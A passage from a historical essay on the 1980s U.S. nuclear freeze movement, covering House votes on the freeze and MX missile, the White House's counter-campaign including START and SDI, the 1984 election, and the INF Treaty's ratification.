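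Illinois was near the upper end of that range. Illinois Issues (1983) reported that the state's Republicans voted against the freeze and its Democrats voted for it, with one clear exception, the Chicago Democrat William Lipinski. The state had 12 Democrats and 10 Republicans in the House. If all of them voted, 11 of the 12 Democrats (92 percent) and none of the Republicans supported the freeze.

The freeze was thus a mainly Democratic position in the House by May 1983, and probably by the summer of 1982. The parties' House leaders had already taken opposite sides in a special debate in the spring of 1982. Speaker Tip O'Neill, a Democrat, hoped the freeze resolution would stop the arms race, while the Republican leader, Robert Michel, defended the nuclear deterrent as a moral necessity. But Reagan had declared his opposition before the first of these roll calls, so we cannot tell from them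 how many Republicans would have supported a freeze if he had not opposed it. The closest comparison is the 1970 Senate resolution, which two Republicans wrote and which a Republican president did not campaign against.

### Voting for the freeze and the MX

A sizable minority of House Republicans opposed the MX missile. On 7 December 1982 the House voted 245 to 176 to delete all $988 million for the missile from a spending bill, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 751*. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* gives a different total but reports that 50 Republicans voted against the missile. If that count is right, the other 195 votes came from Democrats, and 26 to 28 percent of Republicans and 81 to 85 percent of Democrats voted to delete the money, allowing for absences. The gap between the parties was then 53 to 59 percentage points.

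Those Republicans could oppose the missile without agreeing with the peace movement. Two weeks before the vote, Reagan had proposed placing 100 of the missiles close together in new silos in Wyoming, and critics doubted they would survive a Soviet strike there. Worries about the budget deficit also counted against the missile. The following spring, a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended putting the 100 missiles in existing silos, developing a smaller missile and pursuing arms control. On 24 May 1983, twenty days after passing the freeze resolution, the House voted to support the commission's recommendations. Reagan thanked members of both parties and said the vote would help to "reduce the level of nuclear weapons".

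The House kept funding the MX missile after that. In July, a proposal to strike the authorisation to buy it failed by 207 to 220 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 248*). In November, a proposal to cut $2.2 billion for it failed by 208 to 217 (Voteview, *Key Vote 98th Congress > House > Vote 409*).

At least 63 of the 278 members who voted for the freeze in May also voted for the MX missile in July, since only 207 members voted against the missile and at most eight were absent. If seven of those 63 had opposed the MX in July, it would have lost. In November, five switched votes would have defeated it.

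These members did not contradict the resolution, which allowed new deployments until both countries had ratified a freeze. They could also argue, as Reagan did, that the Soviet Union would negotiate more seriously if it faced a new American missile. Critics thought such bargaining chips wasted money and made reductions harder. A member who accepted Reagan's argument could vote for a freeze in principle and keep supporting the missile until there was an agreement.

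### The build-down

The build-down turned this position into a formula under which a country could deploy new warheads if it retired a larger number of old ones. William Cohen, a Maine Republican, and Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, promoted the idea in the Senate. The resolution the House passed in May 1983 asked congressional committees to study the build-down, and a Senate committee considered including it in a freeze resolution, according to a catalogue entry for a Government Printing Office document (U.S. G.P.O., 1983).

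If a country with 7,500 missile warheads must retire two for every new one, its total falls by one with each new warhead. By comparison, Reagan's own START proposal would have cut each side to about 5,000 warheads, a reduction of at least a third.

| Choice | Old warheads | New warheads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 7,500 | 0 | 7,500 |
| Build-down, 100 new MX missiles | 5,500 | 1,000 | 6,500 |
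| Build-down to the START ceiling | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The build-down looks better than the freeze if one counts only warheads, since deploying 100 MX missiles would reduce the total by 1,000. But under the build-down, the arsenal shrinks only when the country deploys new warheads. To reach a total of 5,000, it would have to deploy 2,500 new warheads, which would then make up half of its arsenal.

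That was a serious problem for people who worried about the weapons' capabilities as well as their number. A warhead accurate enough to destroy a missile in its silo is more useful for striking first, and an opponent who fears losing his missiles has more reason to launch them early in a crisis. Washington County Heritage's *Nuclear Freeze*, a selection from the papers of the Oregon congressman Les AuCoin, includes a document titled "Nuclear 'Build Down': More First-Strike Weapons, Not Less". Even so, the build-down gave a Republican or a moderate Democrat a good answer to a constituent who asked about the arms race, because he could claim to want fewer warheads than the freeze movement did.

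### Did the campaign go to Congress too early?

Maar argues that politicians undermined the campaign by using the freeze to win elections while compromising on the resolution. He quotes David Cortright, then the leader of the peace group SANE, who wrote that the legislation "fell far short" of what activists had expected. In Maar's view, the funding of the MX showed that support in Congress was more rhetorical than real. This criticism has some force, because Forsberg and Sommaripa had planned to educate the public before entering electoral politics. The resolution reached Congress only two years after the Call, when many Americans still had not heard of the campaign.

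The defence of working through Congress is that activists had to do it at some point. Voters in Vermont could ask for a freeze, but only Congress could withhold money from the MX missile, and a treaty would need the Senate's approval. Wittner also says pressure in Congress helped force the administration to change its public position on nuclear war. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials had feared the movement could weaken congressional support for new nuclear weapons.

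Waiting might not have helped, either. Activists did not control when Kennedy and Hatfield introduced a resolution, or what Jackson and Warner did. If activists had stayed away from Congress in 1982, members could have satisfied worried voters with a freeze that let both countries keep building. A stricter demand might not have done better. The House rejected the stronger version in August 1982 and passed the weaker one in May 1983, and the Senate refused to pass a freeze in either year.

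The critics have a stronger case about the MX. After the August defeat, the campaign's Washington representative, Reuben McCornack, said that its main objective had been to put members on record. By the following May, a vote for the freeze was a poor guide to what a member would do, and at least 63 of the members who voted for it later voted for the missile. If the campaign had asked members for both votes, its majority for the resolution would have been smaller, but it needed only seven more votes in July to stop the MX in the House.

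## The White House answer to the freeze and the 1984 election

The members of Congress who voted for both the freeze and the MX had accepted one of Reagan's main arguments, that the Soviet Union would agree to cuts only if it faced new American weapons. Opponents also argued that nobody could fully verify a freeze and that it would preserve a Soviet lead. Some opponents were not Republicans. Charles Krauthammer, who defended nuclear deterrence against the freeze movement in *The New Republic* in 1982, had written speeches for Mondale two years earlier.

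### The case against the freeze

Jeffrey Barlow, a policy analyst, set out the case in detail in the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), which the conservative think tank published the day after the November ballots. He compared the two arsenals using these figures:

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,052 | 1,398 | Soviet, 1.3 to 1 |
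| Submarine missile launchers | 520 | 989 | Soviet, 1.9 to 1 |
| Bombers, including medium-range ones | 376 | 835 | Soviet, 2.2 to 1 |
| Missile throw-weight, in pounds | 3.3 million | 12.0 million | Soviet, 3.7 to 1 |
| Warheads | about 9,000 | about 7,500 | American, 1.2 to 1 |
| Equivalent megatons | 2,107 | 8,440 | Soviet, 4.0 to 1 |

Throw-weight is the weight the missiles can carry, counting the warheads and the compartment that holds them. Equivalent megatons measure destructive power against cities. A larger bomb wastes more of its energy, so an eight-megaton warhead counts as four one-megaton warheads. Barlow concluded that the United States led in little except the number of warheads, and that a freeze would make the Soviet advantage permanent.

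Freeze supporters replied that these leads made no practical difference, because each side could already destroy the other many times over. Barlow thought this ignored the United States' plan to strike second, after a surprise attack that could destroy most of its land-based missiles and bombers and almost half of its missile submarines. The country therefore needed many more warheads than a layman would think sufficient.

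However, roughly half of the American warheads were on submarines, and even on Barlow's assumptions, more than 2,000 of those would survive. That seems ample to deter an attack by threatening Soviet cities. It is less clear that it would be enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos as well, since submarine missiles were then less accurate than land-based ones. The administration wanted to be able to attack military targets, so it disagreed with freeze supporters about the purpose of the weapons as well as their number.

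Barlow also counted at least 19 new or improved Soviet missiles since 1971, compared with three American ones. Reagan made the same point in a televised address on 22 November 1982, saying that "while the Soviet Union has raced, we have not" (Reagan Library, 1982). But if the Soviet Union had been building faster, a freeze might have restrained it more. The opponents' best answer was that the United States was about to deploy a new generation of weapons, and a freeze would have stopped it just as it began to catch up.

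Barlow raised the familiar verification problems of warheads hidden in silos and production hidden in factories, and added that satellites and radar could not show whether new software had made a missile more accurate. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit inspectors, and he asked why the freeze resolutions did not require inspections. He also expected governments to overlook cheating, because he thought a government that wanted to keep an agreement would tend to convince itself that the other side was complying. By his account, American officials had raised apparent violations of SALT I and dropped the matter after the Soviets denied them.

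Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, quotes Forsberg's contrary view that existing surveillance could verify a freeze on missiles and aircraft more easily than it could verify the SALT agreements. Herbert Scoville, the president of the Arms Control Association, likewise argued that a complete halt was easier to verify than a ceiling that let some programmes continue. Under a ceiling, analysts have to count the permitted missiles, whereas under a complete halt any new missile is a violation. This is a good argument about flight tests and deployment. A ban on flight tests would even have helped with software, because neither side could have relied on untested guidance. But the argument does not work for factories, where Barlow was right that surveillance from a distance was not enough.

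Barlow drew his evidence about Soviet incentives from earlier negotiations. He argued that Moscow had accepted the ABM Treaty to stop a more advanced American system, and had agreed in 1980 to discuss its intermediate-range missiles only after NATO decided to deploy its own.

The campaign replied that a freeze was only the first step and reductions would follow. That does not really explain why Moscow would later give up weapons for nothing. A better reply is that a new weapon can also give the other side a reason to build, as when the Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its missiles after the United States had done so. The White House and the campaign therefore disagreed partly about how Soviet leaders would respond to the MX, and neither could settle that in 1982.

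### The first response: sympathy and a counter-offer

The government was slow to take the movement seriously. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randy Kehler, 1987* (1987), Kehler recalls visiting the State Department with Forsberg in early 1982. Kehler thought the official they met had no idea who they were. The official admitted that the European demonstrations of the previous autumn were a little frightening, but assured them that popular protests soon pass.

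By April, national security adviser William Clark was writing in a memo, which Maar quotes, that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". Clark led the creation of the interdepartmental Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. According to Santese, the group wanted to reach people who feared a nuclear war before they became activists and persuade them that Reagan's policies were the best way to prevent one.

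White House advisers at first recommended avoiding a fight with the movement's supporters. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) quotes Clark's warning that a "we/they" attitude would turn the evangelist Billy Graham, forty Catholic bishops or the mayor of Pella, Iowa, into antagonists. Red Cavaney, who worked on relations with outside groups, advised officials not to deride people whose reasons for supporting a freeze might be moral. An assistant to the chief of staff wanted the administration to adopt the word "freeze", as Reagan had in effect done by endorsing Jackson and Warner's resolution.

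In his radio address of 17 April 1982, Reagan rejected a freeze but treated its supporters as people who shared his aim. He spoke the day before a week of teach-ins and vigils about nuclear war began in 650 communities. He said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and told those who protested against it, "I'm with you" (Reagan Library, 1982). He argued that a freeze would perpetuate "current disparities" in the military balance, in the words of a New York Times summary reproduced in *Saturday April 17, 1982* (1982).

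The START proposal gave those people something else to support. Reagan announced it at Eureka College on 9 May, sixteen months after taking office, when nearly half the public thought he had not done enough to reduce the risk of war. Santese writes that the speech followed recommendations from the first meeting of Clark's group. It was meant to reassure worried Americans, a Congress considering its own resolutions, and allied governments under pressure at home.

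START was a real alternative in that it asked for deep cuts, which a freeze did not. But its terms were harder on the Soviet Union. Each side could keep 5,000 missile warheads, with no more than half on land-based missiles. The United States already met that second limit, while the Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on such missiles and would have had to remove more than half of them. Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who judged that most observers took the proposal as a way to stalemate arms control. The journalist Strobe Talbott suggested "STALL" as a better acronym. START was still useful at home without Soviet agreement, because Republicans on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee could vote for it in June instead of a freeze. Broomfield's substitute drew on the same idea in August.

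The administration also campaigned against the state ballot questions. Elizabeth Dole, who ran the White House office that dealt with outside groups, organised a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort" that lobbied the governor, sent speakers to the state and placed newspaper articles. In California, the actor Charlton Heston appeared in an advertisement claiming that the Soviet Union would not honour a freeze and that nobody could verify one. Supporters of the freeze spent about $2 million on their own advertisements there. The campaign against the freeze was ordinary campaigning about the merits of a policy, and it lost in every state that voted on the question except Arizona.

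### The charge that Moscow was behind the freeze

Around the time of the 1982 midterms, Reagan began to attack the movement itself. That November he claimed there was "no question" that foreign agents had helped create and sustain it. According to Peterson, when reporters asked for evidence, a White House spokesman referred them to State Department reports and to articles in *Reader's Digest*, *Commentary* and *The American Spectator*. Reagan called most supporters "sincere and well-intentioned", which implied that Moscow had fooled them.

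In December he added that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had been the first to propose a freeze, in February 1981. This was wrong, since Hatfield had proposed one in 1979.

Investigators did not support the charge either. That December, Edward Boland, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said the committee's hearings had produced no evidence of Soviet direction. An FBI report declassified in March 1983 found that the Kremlin did not "directly control or manipulate" the American movement. The Soviet government certainly hoped to benefit from Western protests, above all those against NATO's new missiles in Europe, but that did not mean it ran them. Kehler remembered that even his office in St. Louis could not keep an up-to-date list of the groups calling themselves freeze groups, let alone direct them.

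The accusation also had little to do with the arguments about verification or the military balance. If Moscow had liked the freeze, that might have been a reason to examine the terms more carefully, but it would not have changed them. The accusation gave people who distrusted the Soviet Union a reason to distrust the freeze's supporters.

A poll of 1,019 registered voters for TIME on 8 and 9 December 1982 suggests that the charge had some effect. In it, 39 percent agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. Only 32 percent saw the movement as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 percent in June, while 54 percent thought it mostly involved people who had often protested before. Peterson writes that the charge did not gain much traction, but 39 percent seems a lot for a claim with so little evidence. Polls in 1983, however, still found about 72 percent in favour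 of a freeze, so many people must have liked the proposal while doubting the people promoting it.

The same poll suggests that Reagan's argument about the military balance persuaded some people even as his own standing fell. The share who thought the United States had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself dropped from 71 percent in October to 59 percent in December, after his televised address with charts of Soviet spending. Over the same two months, the share who thought he was providing "real leadership" fell from 36 to 30 percent. Still, 51 percent opposed producing the MX missile, which he had used the address to promote.

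### Churches and the "evil empire"

The White House worried especially about Catholics, because Republicans had lost seven percent of the Catholic vote between 1980 and 1982. An unsigned memo of December 1982 proposed using Reagan's opposition to abortion to divide the bishops over whether abortion or the freeze mattered more. Morton Blackwell, who worked in the same office as Cavaney, also suggested drawing attention to abortion, on which the bishops and the president agreed. Both ideas relied on reminding Catholics of other reasons to support Reagan and did not address whether a freeze was wise.

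Cavaney expected evangelical Protestants to be easier to win over, and he assumed virtually all of them would oppose the freeze. But a Gallup poll published in July 1983 found that they supported it by about three to one, much like other Americans. The preacher Jerry Falwell, who ran newspaper advertisements attacking "freezeniks" and "ultra libs", disagreed with most evangelicals about the freeze.

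Reagan addressed the National Association of Evangelicals in Orlando on 8 March 1983 and called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". He repeated his claim that a freeze would remove Moscow's incentive to negotiate, but said he would accept one "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires". The speech presented a question about missile numbers as part of a struggle between good and evil, in which a conservative Christian would have little doubt which side to take. If the Gallup figure is right, though, most evangelicals still favoured a freeze after hearing Reagan's view.

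### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Two weeks later, Reagan's tone was quite different in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983). He acknowledged that deterrence through the threat of retaliation had worked. He then asked whether the country could instead intercept missiles before they landed, and invited scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The House had begun debating the freeze resolution a week before the speech.

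Some of Reagan's allies had wanted missile defence partly to answer the freeze movement. The physicist Edward Teller wrote to him in July 1982 that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to advocates of a freeze. Maar records that a Heritage Foundation writer predicted a defence in space would turn the movement "inside out". Santese reads the speech as part of the effort that Clark's group had begun the year before. The timing and language make this plausible, but the hopes of Teller and others do not prove Reagan's own motive, and he had disliked nuclear weapons long before anyone campaigned for a freeze.

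SDI had political advantages as an alternative to the freeze. It promised protection from nuclear weapons without requiring anyone to trust the Soviet Union, and most Americans already believed such a defence was possible. It also let Reagan speak of eliminating nuclear weapons, which made the freeze look less ambitious. But SDI did not answer the argument for a freeze. A shield that might work decades later was no reason to keep building missiles in the meantime, and an opponent could respond to it by building more missiles.

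The Freeze campaign replied that SDI would extend the arms race into space, break the ABM Treaty and make agreements harder to reach. It also warned that no major American weapons system had ever gone through research and testing without being deployed. But its leaders found it hard to organise people against a research project. They added SDI to their fact sheets but held no public events specifically about it. For the rest of 1983 they concentrated on the bilateral freeze and the missiles due to go to Europe.

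The speech took effect slowly and did not stop the House from passing its freeze resolution six weeks later. According to the summary of GBH's *Interview with Randy Kehler, 1987* (1987), Kehler did not take the speech seriously at first but came to see it as a highly effective manoeuvre that had hurt the movement. Gallup took its last poll on the freeze in September 1984, and pollsters then asked about SDI instead. That change is weak evidence about public opinion, but it suggests that Reagan had shifted the debate from the freeze to SDI.

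### The Democrats and the freeze in 1984

Reagan looked beatable at the start of 1983. Unemployment had reached 10.8 percent in December, his approval rating was down to 35 percent in January, and in the TIME poll 46 percent of voters hoped he would not run again, while 39 percent hoped he would. The freeze was popular and Reagan opposed it, so it was an obvious proposal for his rivals to adopt. Every Democratic candidate for president endorsed it except Reubin Askew, a former governor of Florida.

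So many candidates endorsed the freeze that it did little to distinguish them. Senator Alan Cranston of California made it the centre of his campaign but withdrew after the New Hampshire primary. That suggests the freeze was not decisive even for Democratic primary voters, though Cranston had other weaknesses as a candidate. According to Maar, activists who wanted the strongest supporter of the freeze tended to favour the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, while the more pragmatic ones backed Mondale.

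Mondale won the Democratic nomination, and the party put the freeze in its platform. The Republican platform supported SDI and Reagan's approach to arms reduction, and did not include the freeze.

Forsberg was unhappy with how Democrats had adopted her proposal. In interviews carried by ZNetwork in the 1990s, she complained that each candidate offered to stop different weapons and that Mondale "didn't offer to stop anything and still said he was for the Freeze". She thought the Democratic Party had co-opted the movement, and that its lip service made Reagan look good because he always seemed to believe what he said. Her criticism of Mondale is too harsh, since he opposed both the MX and the B-1 bomber. But stopping two American weapons was the kind of piecemeal, one-sided restraint that the Call was meant to replace.

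She had proposed a firmer test in Congress, under which members would fund new nuclear weapons only if the president had first proposed a freeze to Moscow and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Members who voted for this condition could not so easily have supported both the freeze and the MX. The condition would also have made the freeze harder to dismiss as unilateral, since the United States could have resumed building if the Soviet Union refused.

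Kehler was also greatly disappointed by the Democratic candidates' tepid backing in 1984, according to the GBH summary of his 1987 interview. The politicians had wanted the movement's support against Reagan, but he and Forsberg thought the freeze had received little in return.

The campaign meanwhile reached the electoral stage that Forsberg and Sommaripa had planned for that year. Its political arm, Freeze Voter '84, worked to defeat Reagan. This choice was hard to avoid because Reagan opposed the freeze and his opponent supported it, but it tied the freeze to the Democratic nominee even though many Republican voters liked the proposal.

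Reagan's speech of 16 January 1984 offered nothing new on the freeze itself, but it made it harder to argue that re-electing him would bring war closer. He spoke of compromise and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally. He suggested that if the couples could understand each other, they might talk about their children and their work rather than their governments.

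### Was the result a verdict on the freeze?

Reagan won 59 percent of the vote and 49 states, leaving Mondale with Minnesota and the District of Columbia. Polls make it unlikely that the country had changed its mind about the freeze. If 72 percent of voters favoured a freeze, as in the 1983 polls, and 59 percent voted for Reagan, then at least 31 percent did both. The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher level of support.

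| Support for a freeze | Voters who must have backed both it and Reagan | As a share of Reagan's voters |
|---|---|---|
| 58%, as in the ten states' ballots | At least 17% | At least 29% |
| 72%, as in the 1983 polls | At least 31% | At least 53% |
| 75%, the lowest figure Ellsberg recalled | At least 34% | At least 58% |

Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and campaigned against the arms race for much of the 1980s, told ZNetwork that polls had put 75 to 85 percent of the public on the movement's side. But Maar thinks support began to wane after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. Support in November 1984 is therefore uncertain, and not everyone who answers polls votes. Even so, the lowest row implies that more than a quarter of Reagan's voters favoured a freeze, and if support stayed near its 1983 level, most of them did.

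The economy is a better explanation of Reagan's victory. In early 1983 he was unpopular and the freeze was popular. By the election, unemployment had fallen to a little over 7 percent, about where it had been when he first won, and his approval rating had risen to nearly 60 percent. The economy had changed most in that time, so it makes sense to look there for the cause of his recovery. He was also a much better performer than Mondale, who had told voters that he would raise their taxes.

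The congressional results support the same conclusion. Democrats kept the House and gained two seats in the Senate. In Illinois, which Reagan carried, Paul Simon, a Democratic congressman who supported the freeze, unseated a Republican senator. As far as anyone can tell, the freeze was not why Simon won, but supporting it evidently did not stop him from winning over some of Reagan's voters.

Ellsberg drew the gloomier conclusion that the arms race had been "a rather low priority in people's minds". This fits the evidence better than the idea that voters had turned against the freeze. It may not fully explain the result, because some people who cared a great deal about nuclear war could have decided that Reagan would prevent it. Santese reports that some analysts credited his landslide partly to his success in reassuring the public about war and peace. Either way, Reagan could win without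 persuading the freeze's supporters that it was a bad idea, as long as many of them cared more about something else or felt safe enough with him.

### Why the freeze became a Democratic cause

The movement's founders came from the peace movement, which made the freeze easier to attack later, but their background alone did not keep Republican voters away. By December 1982, most voters thought the movement consisted mainly of habitual protesters. Yet it had the same founders when western Massachusetts voted for a freeze in 1980 and when North Dakota did so in 1982. Kehler attributed the 1980 result to voters not connecting the freeze with their choice of president. Local reporters told him they could not find anyone to argue the other side.

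Reagan's opposition explains more, at least among politicians, than the public relations campaign, much of which was clumsy. A Republican congressman who supported an immediate freeze was voting against his president's defence programme, regardless of the claims about Soviet agents, and the White House pressed wavering members directly. Reagan's opposition had less effect on Republican voters. The polls on evangelicals, and the likely views of Reagan's voters in 1984, suggest that many Republican voters kept supporting a freeze after he rejected it.

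The Democrats' embrace of the freeze also began early. Kennedy, who was considering a run for president until late 1982, introduced his resolution with Hatfield three weeks before Reagan came out against an immediate freeze. Kennedy's sponsorship gave Republicans a partisan reason to be wary, but Hatfield was a Republican, and Reagan's weapons programme would have put him at odds with a freeze whoever sponsored it. The AFL-CIO's endorsement and the Democratic platform came after the House had divided mainly along party lines, so they cannot have caused that division. But they made it harder to undo and tied the freeze to Mondale, who lost badly.

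These causes are hard to separate fully because Reagan was also the reason the movement had grown so fast. Kehler remembered a joke that the campaign doubled in size every time the president opened his mouth. Ellsberg thought there might have been no freeze movement under anyone else, and that under Reagan it could not win. A movement that recruits people by opposing a Republican president's weapons will attract many who oppose him on other issues. His party's politicians will then have a reason to resist the movement even if their voters like its proposal.

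## Reagan's arms reductions, 1985 to 1988

When Reagan began his second term, he had signed no arms agreements with the Soviet Union and had criticised those of his predecessors. Before he left office, he signed one that led to the destruction of more than 2,600 missiles, and 42 of the Senate's 46 Republicans voted for it. The agreement grew out of an offer he had made in 1981, before most Americans had heard of the freeze.

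### The zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in response, 108 Pershing IIs and 464 cruise missiles, unless negotiations made them unnecessary. On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option, under which the United States would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its land-based intermediate-range missiles.

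Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have given up about 1,100 warheads already in place, and the United States would have given up missiles it had not yet sent to Europe. Some officials behind the offer expected Moscow to refuse, which would leave NATO free to deploy. *America's Conservatives Mustn't Block the Fruits of Peace Through Strength*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, later said the proposal had opened "a global giggle season". The Soviet government refused. The first American missiles reached Europe in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out, and the talks resumed only in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

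Reagan himself seems to have wanted the Soviets to agree to arms reductions. Wittner reports that in the autumn of 1983 he alarmed his secretary of state, George Shultz, by suggesting he might go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

### Geneva and Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. They agreed in principle to halve their long-range weapons and to seek a separate agreement on intermediate-range ones, but settled no details. Reagan came away thinking Gorbachev was less rigid than earlier Soviet leaders, according to *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025), a study of how rival countries improve their relations. When Gorbachev wrote to him proposing nuclear reductions, some officials wanted to dismiss the letter as a publicity stunt. Reagan refused, writing in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how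 we could turn it down".

They met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. By the last session they had reached these positions:

| Issue | Gorbachev | Reagan |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range weapons | Cut by half in five years; eliminate the rest in five more | Cut by half in five years; eliminate all ballistic missiles in five more |
| Intermediate-range missiles | None in Europe; each side keeps 100 warheads elsewhere | The same |
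| ABM Treaty | Neither side withdraws for ten years | The same, after which either side may deploy defences |
| SDI | No testing outside laboratories for ten years | Any testing the ABM Treaty allowed |

Reagan and Gorbachev had a substantive disagreement over long-range weapons, because eliminating only ballistic missiles would have left bombers and cruise missiles, in which the United States was stronger. But they went on to discuss eliminating every nuclear weapon, and the meeting broke down over SDI testing. The ABM Treaty, as the administration now read it, would not have restrained SDI much. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails* explains that officials had adopted a broader interpretation under which the United States could test SDI weapons. Gorbachev therefore insisted on confining tests to the "laboratory", and Reagan refused.

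*Scrap nukes before our luck runs out*, a disarmament advocate's 2026 column in The Korea Times, blames the failure largely on Reagan's insistence that SDI remain "unconstrained". That is slightly unfair, since he did offer to delay deployment for ten years, but nobody could have built the shield by then anyway, so he conceded little. Confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years might not have hurt the programme much either, though Reagan believed it would kill SDI. To protect a defence that did not exist, he gave up far deeper cuts than any freeze supporter had asked for as a first step.

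The agreement on intermediate-range missiles survived because in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on SDI. That summer he also offered to give up the last 100 warheads. This revived the zero option, now extended to the whole world and to some shorter-range missiles.

### What the INF Treaty destroyed

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles, including conventionally armed ones, which inspectors could not reliably tell from nuclear ones. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed these missiles:

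| Missiles destroyed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range | 677 | 889 |
| Shorter range | 169 | 957 |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than two missiles for every American one. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reported that the missiles could deliver about 4,000 warheads, and quoted Senator Cranston's estimate that the treaty eliminated 4 percent of the superpowers' total. The two countries had roughly 65,000 warheads, so the share was closer to 6 percent. Even that overstates the reduction, because each side could remove the nuclear device from a missile before destroying it and reuse the material.

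The inspection terms went well beyond anything in the SALT agreements. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first. American inspectors would live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. The Votkinsk factory mattered because it also made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked very much like the SS-20. The Soviet Union agreed to open the SS-25 shelters so that American satellites could photograph what was inside.

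This gave some support to both sides of the earlier argument over verifying a freeze. Barlow had been right that satellites were not enough to police factories, but he had also pointed to the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors, which ended under Gorbachev. Scoville had argued that a complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling, and this proved true for the SS-20.

The treaty covered far fewer weapons than a freeze in 1982 would have, though a freeze would have destroyed none of the more than 50,000 warheads it applied to. For the United States, though not for the Soviet Union, the treaty mostly undid a deployment that a 1982 freeze would have prevented. The 677 American intermediate-range missiles it covered were Pershing IIs and cruise missiles of types that entered service only from 1983.

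On the Soviet side, the 1987 INF Treaty achieved much more than a freeze, which would have left the SS-20s in place with no comparable American missiles facing them. Reagan had complained about this imbalance, and he could fairly say that holding out for reductions had removed the SS-20s, though it took six years and worked only after a change of leader in Moscow. Meanwhile, both countries kept adding long-range weapons. The United States put fifty MX missiles, carrying 500 warheads in total, into silos between 1986 and 1988, and START was unfinished when Reagan left office.

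### The conservative revolt

Four days before the signing, conservative activists held a press conference to announce an "Anti-Appeasement Alliance". Its leaders were Howard Phillips, who ran the Conservative Caucus, a lobbying group, and Richard Viguerie, who raised money for conservative causes by post. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty* reports that Phillips called the president "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda" and mocked him as a weak man who did what his wife and advisers wanted. Viguerie said Reagan was now allied with "the liberals, the Democrats and the Soviets". These former allies were making much the same charge against Reagan that he had made against the freeze movement five years earlier, when he told the country that foreign agents were manipulating it.

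More prominent figures also criticized the treaty. Four of the six Republican candidates for president opposed it, Dole was undecided, and only Vice-President George Bush supported it. The magazine *National Review* devoted an issue to "Reagan's Suicide Pact", and Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, warned that the treaty undid "40 years of NATO", according to an article by the businessman Stanley Weiss. In 1988 the Conservative Caucus paid for a newspaper advertisement comparing Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who appeased Hitler. Unredacted's *The Conservative Caucus in 1988 Reagan is Chamberlain* (2010) quotes the advertisement's central claim, that the treaty gave Moscow "an increased ability to intimidate and dominate Western Europe".

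The treaty's opponents had a serious argument behind their insults. The Soviet bloc had larger conventional forces in Europe, and NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to compensate. Missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory made it more believable that an invasion would bring the United States into a nuclear war. Jack Kemp, a New York congressman and presidential candidate, held that the only test of an agreement was whether it made the West more secure. In *INF Arms Control*, Kemp (1987) treated the missiles' removal as a danger to NATO's future. The treaty's defenders could reply that the United States still had thousands of other nuclear weapons and some 300,000 troops in Europe, and that NATO had sent the new missiles there to get rid of the SS-20s.

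Reagan answered the critics in a television interview the day before their press conference. He said they knew too little about the treaty's verification terms, and that some of them had "accepted that war is inevitable". This offended even Dole, who challenged him about it at the White House.

The revolt was loud but narrow. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement* pointed out that Viguerie had backed two other candidates before Reagan in 1980 and that Phillips had long been one of Reagan's harshest critics. Both men also had organisations to fund, and Victor Gold, a former press aide to Goldwater, observed that "happy people don't send in money". Polls showed wide public support for the treaty.

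### Why Republican senators voted for it

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the INF Treaty by 17 to 2, with Jesse Helms of North Carolina and Larry Pressler of South Dakota against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Approves INF Treaty, 17-2*. On the floor, opponents tried ten times to amend its text, which would have forced new negotiations with Moscow, but no amendment won more than 26 votes. Helms admitted he was "licked". On 27 May 1988 the Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5. Four Republicans, Helms, Gordon Humphrey, Steve Symms and Malcolm Wallop, and one Democrat, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, voted against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow* lists two Democrats, Joseph Biden and John Glenn, as not voting.

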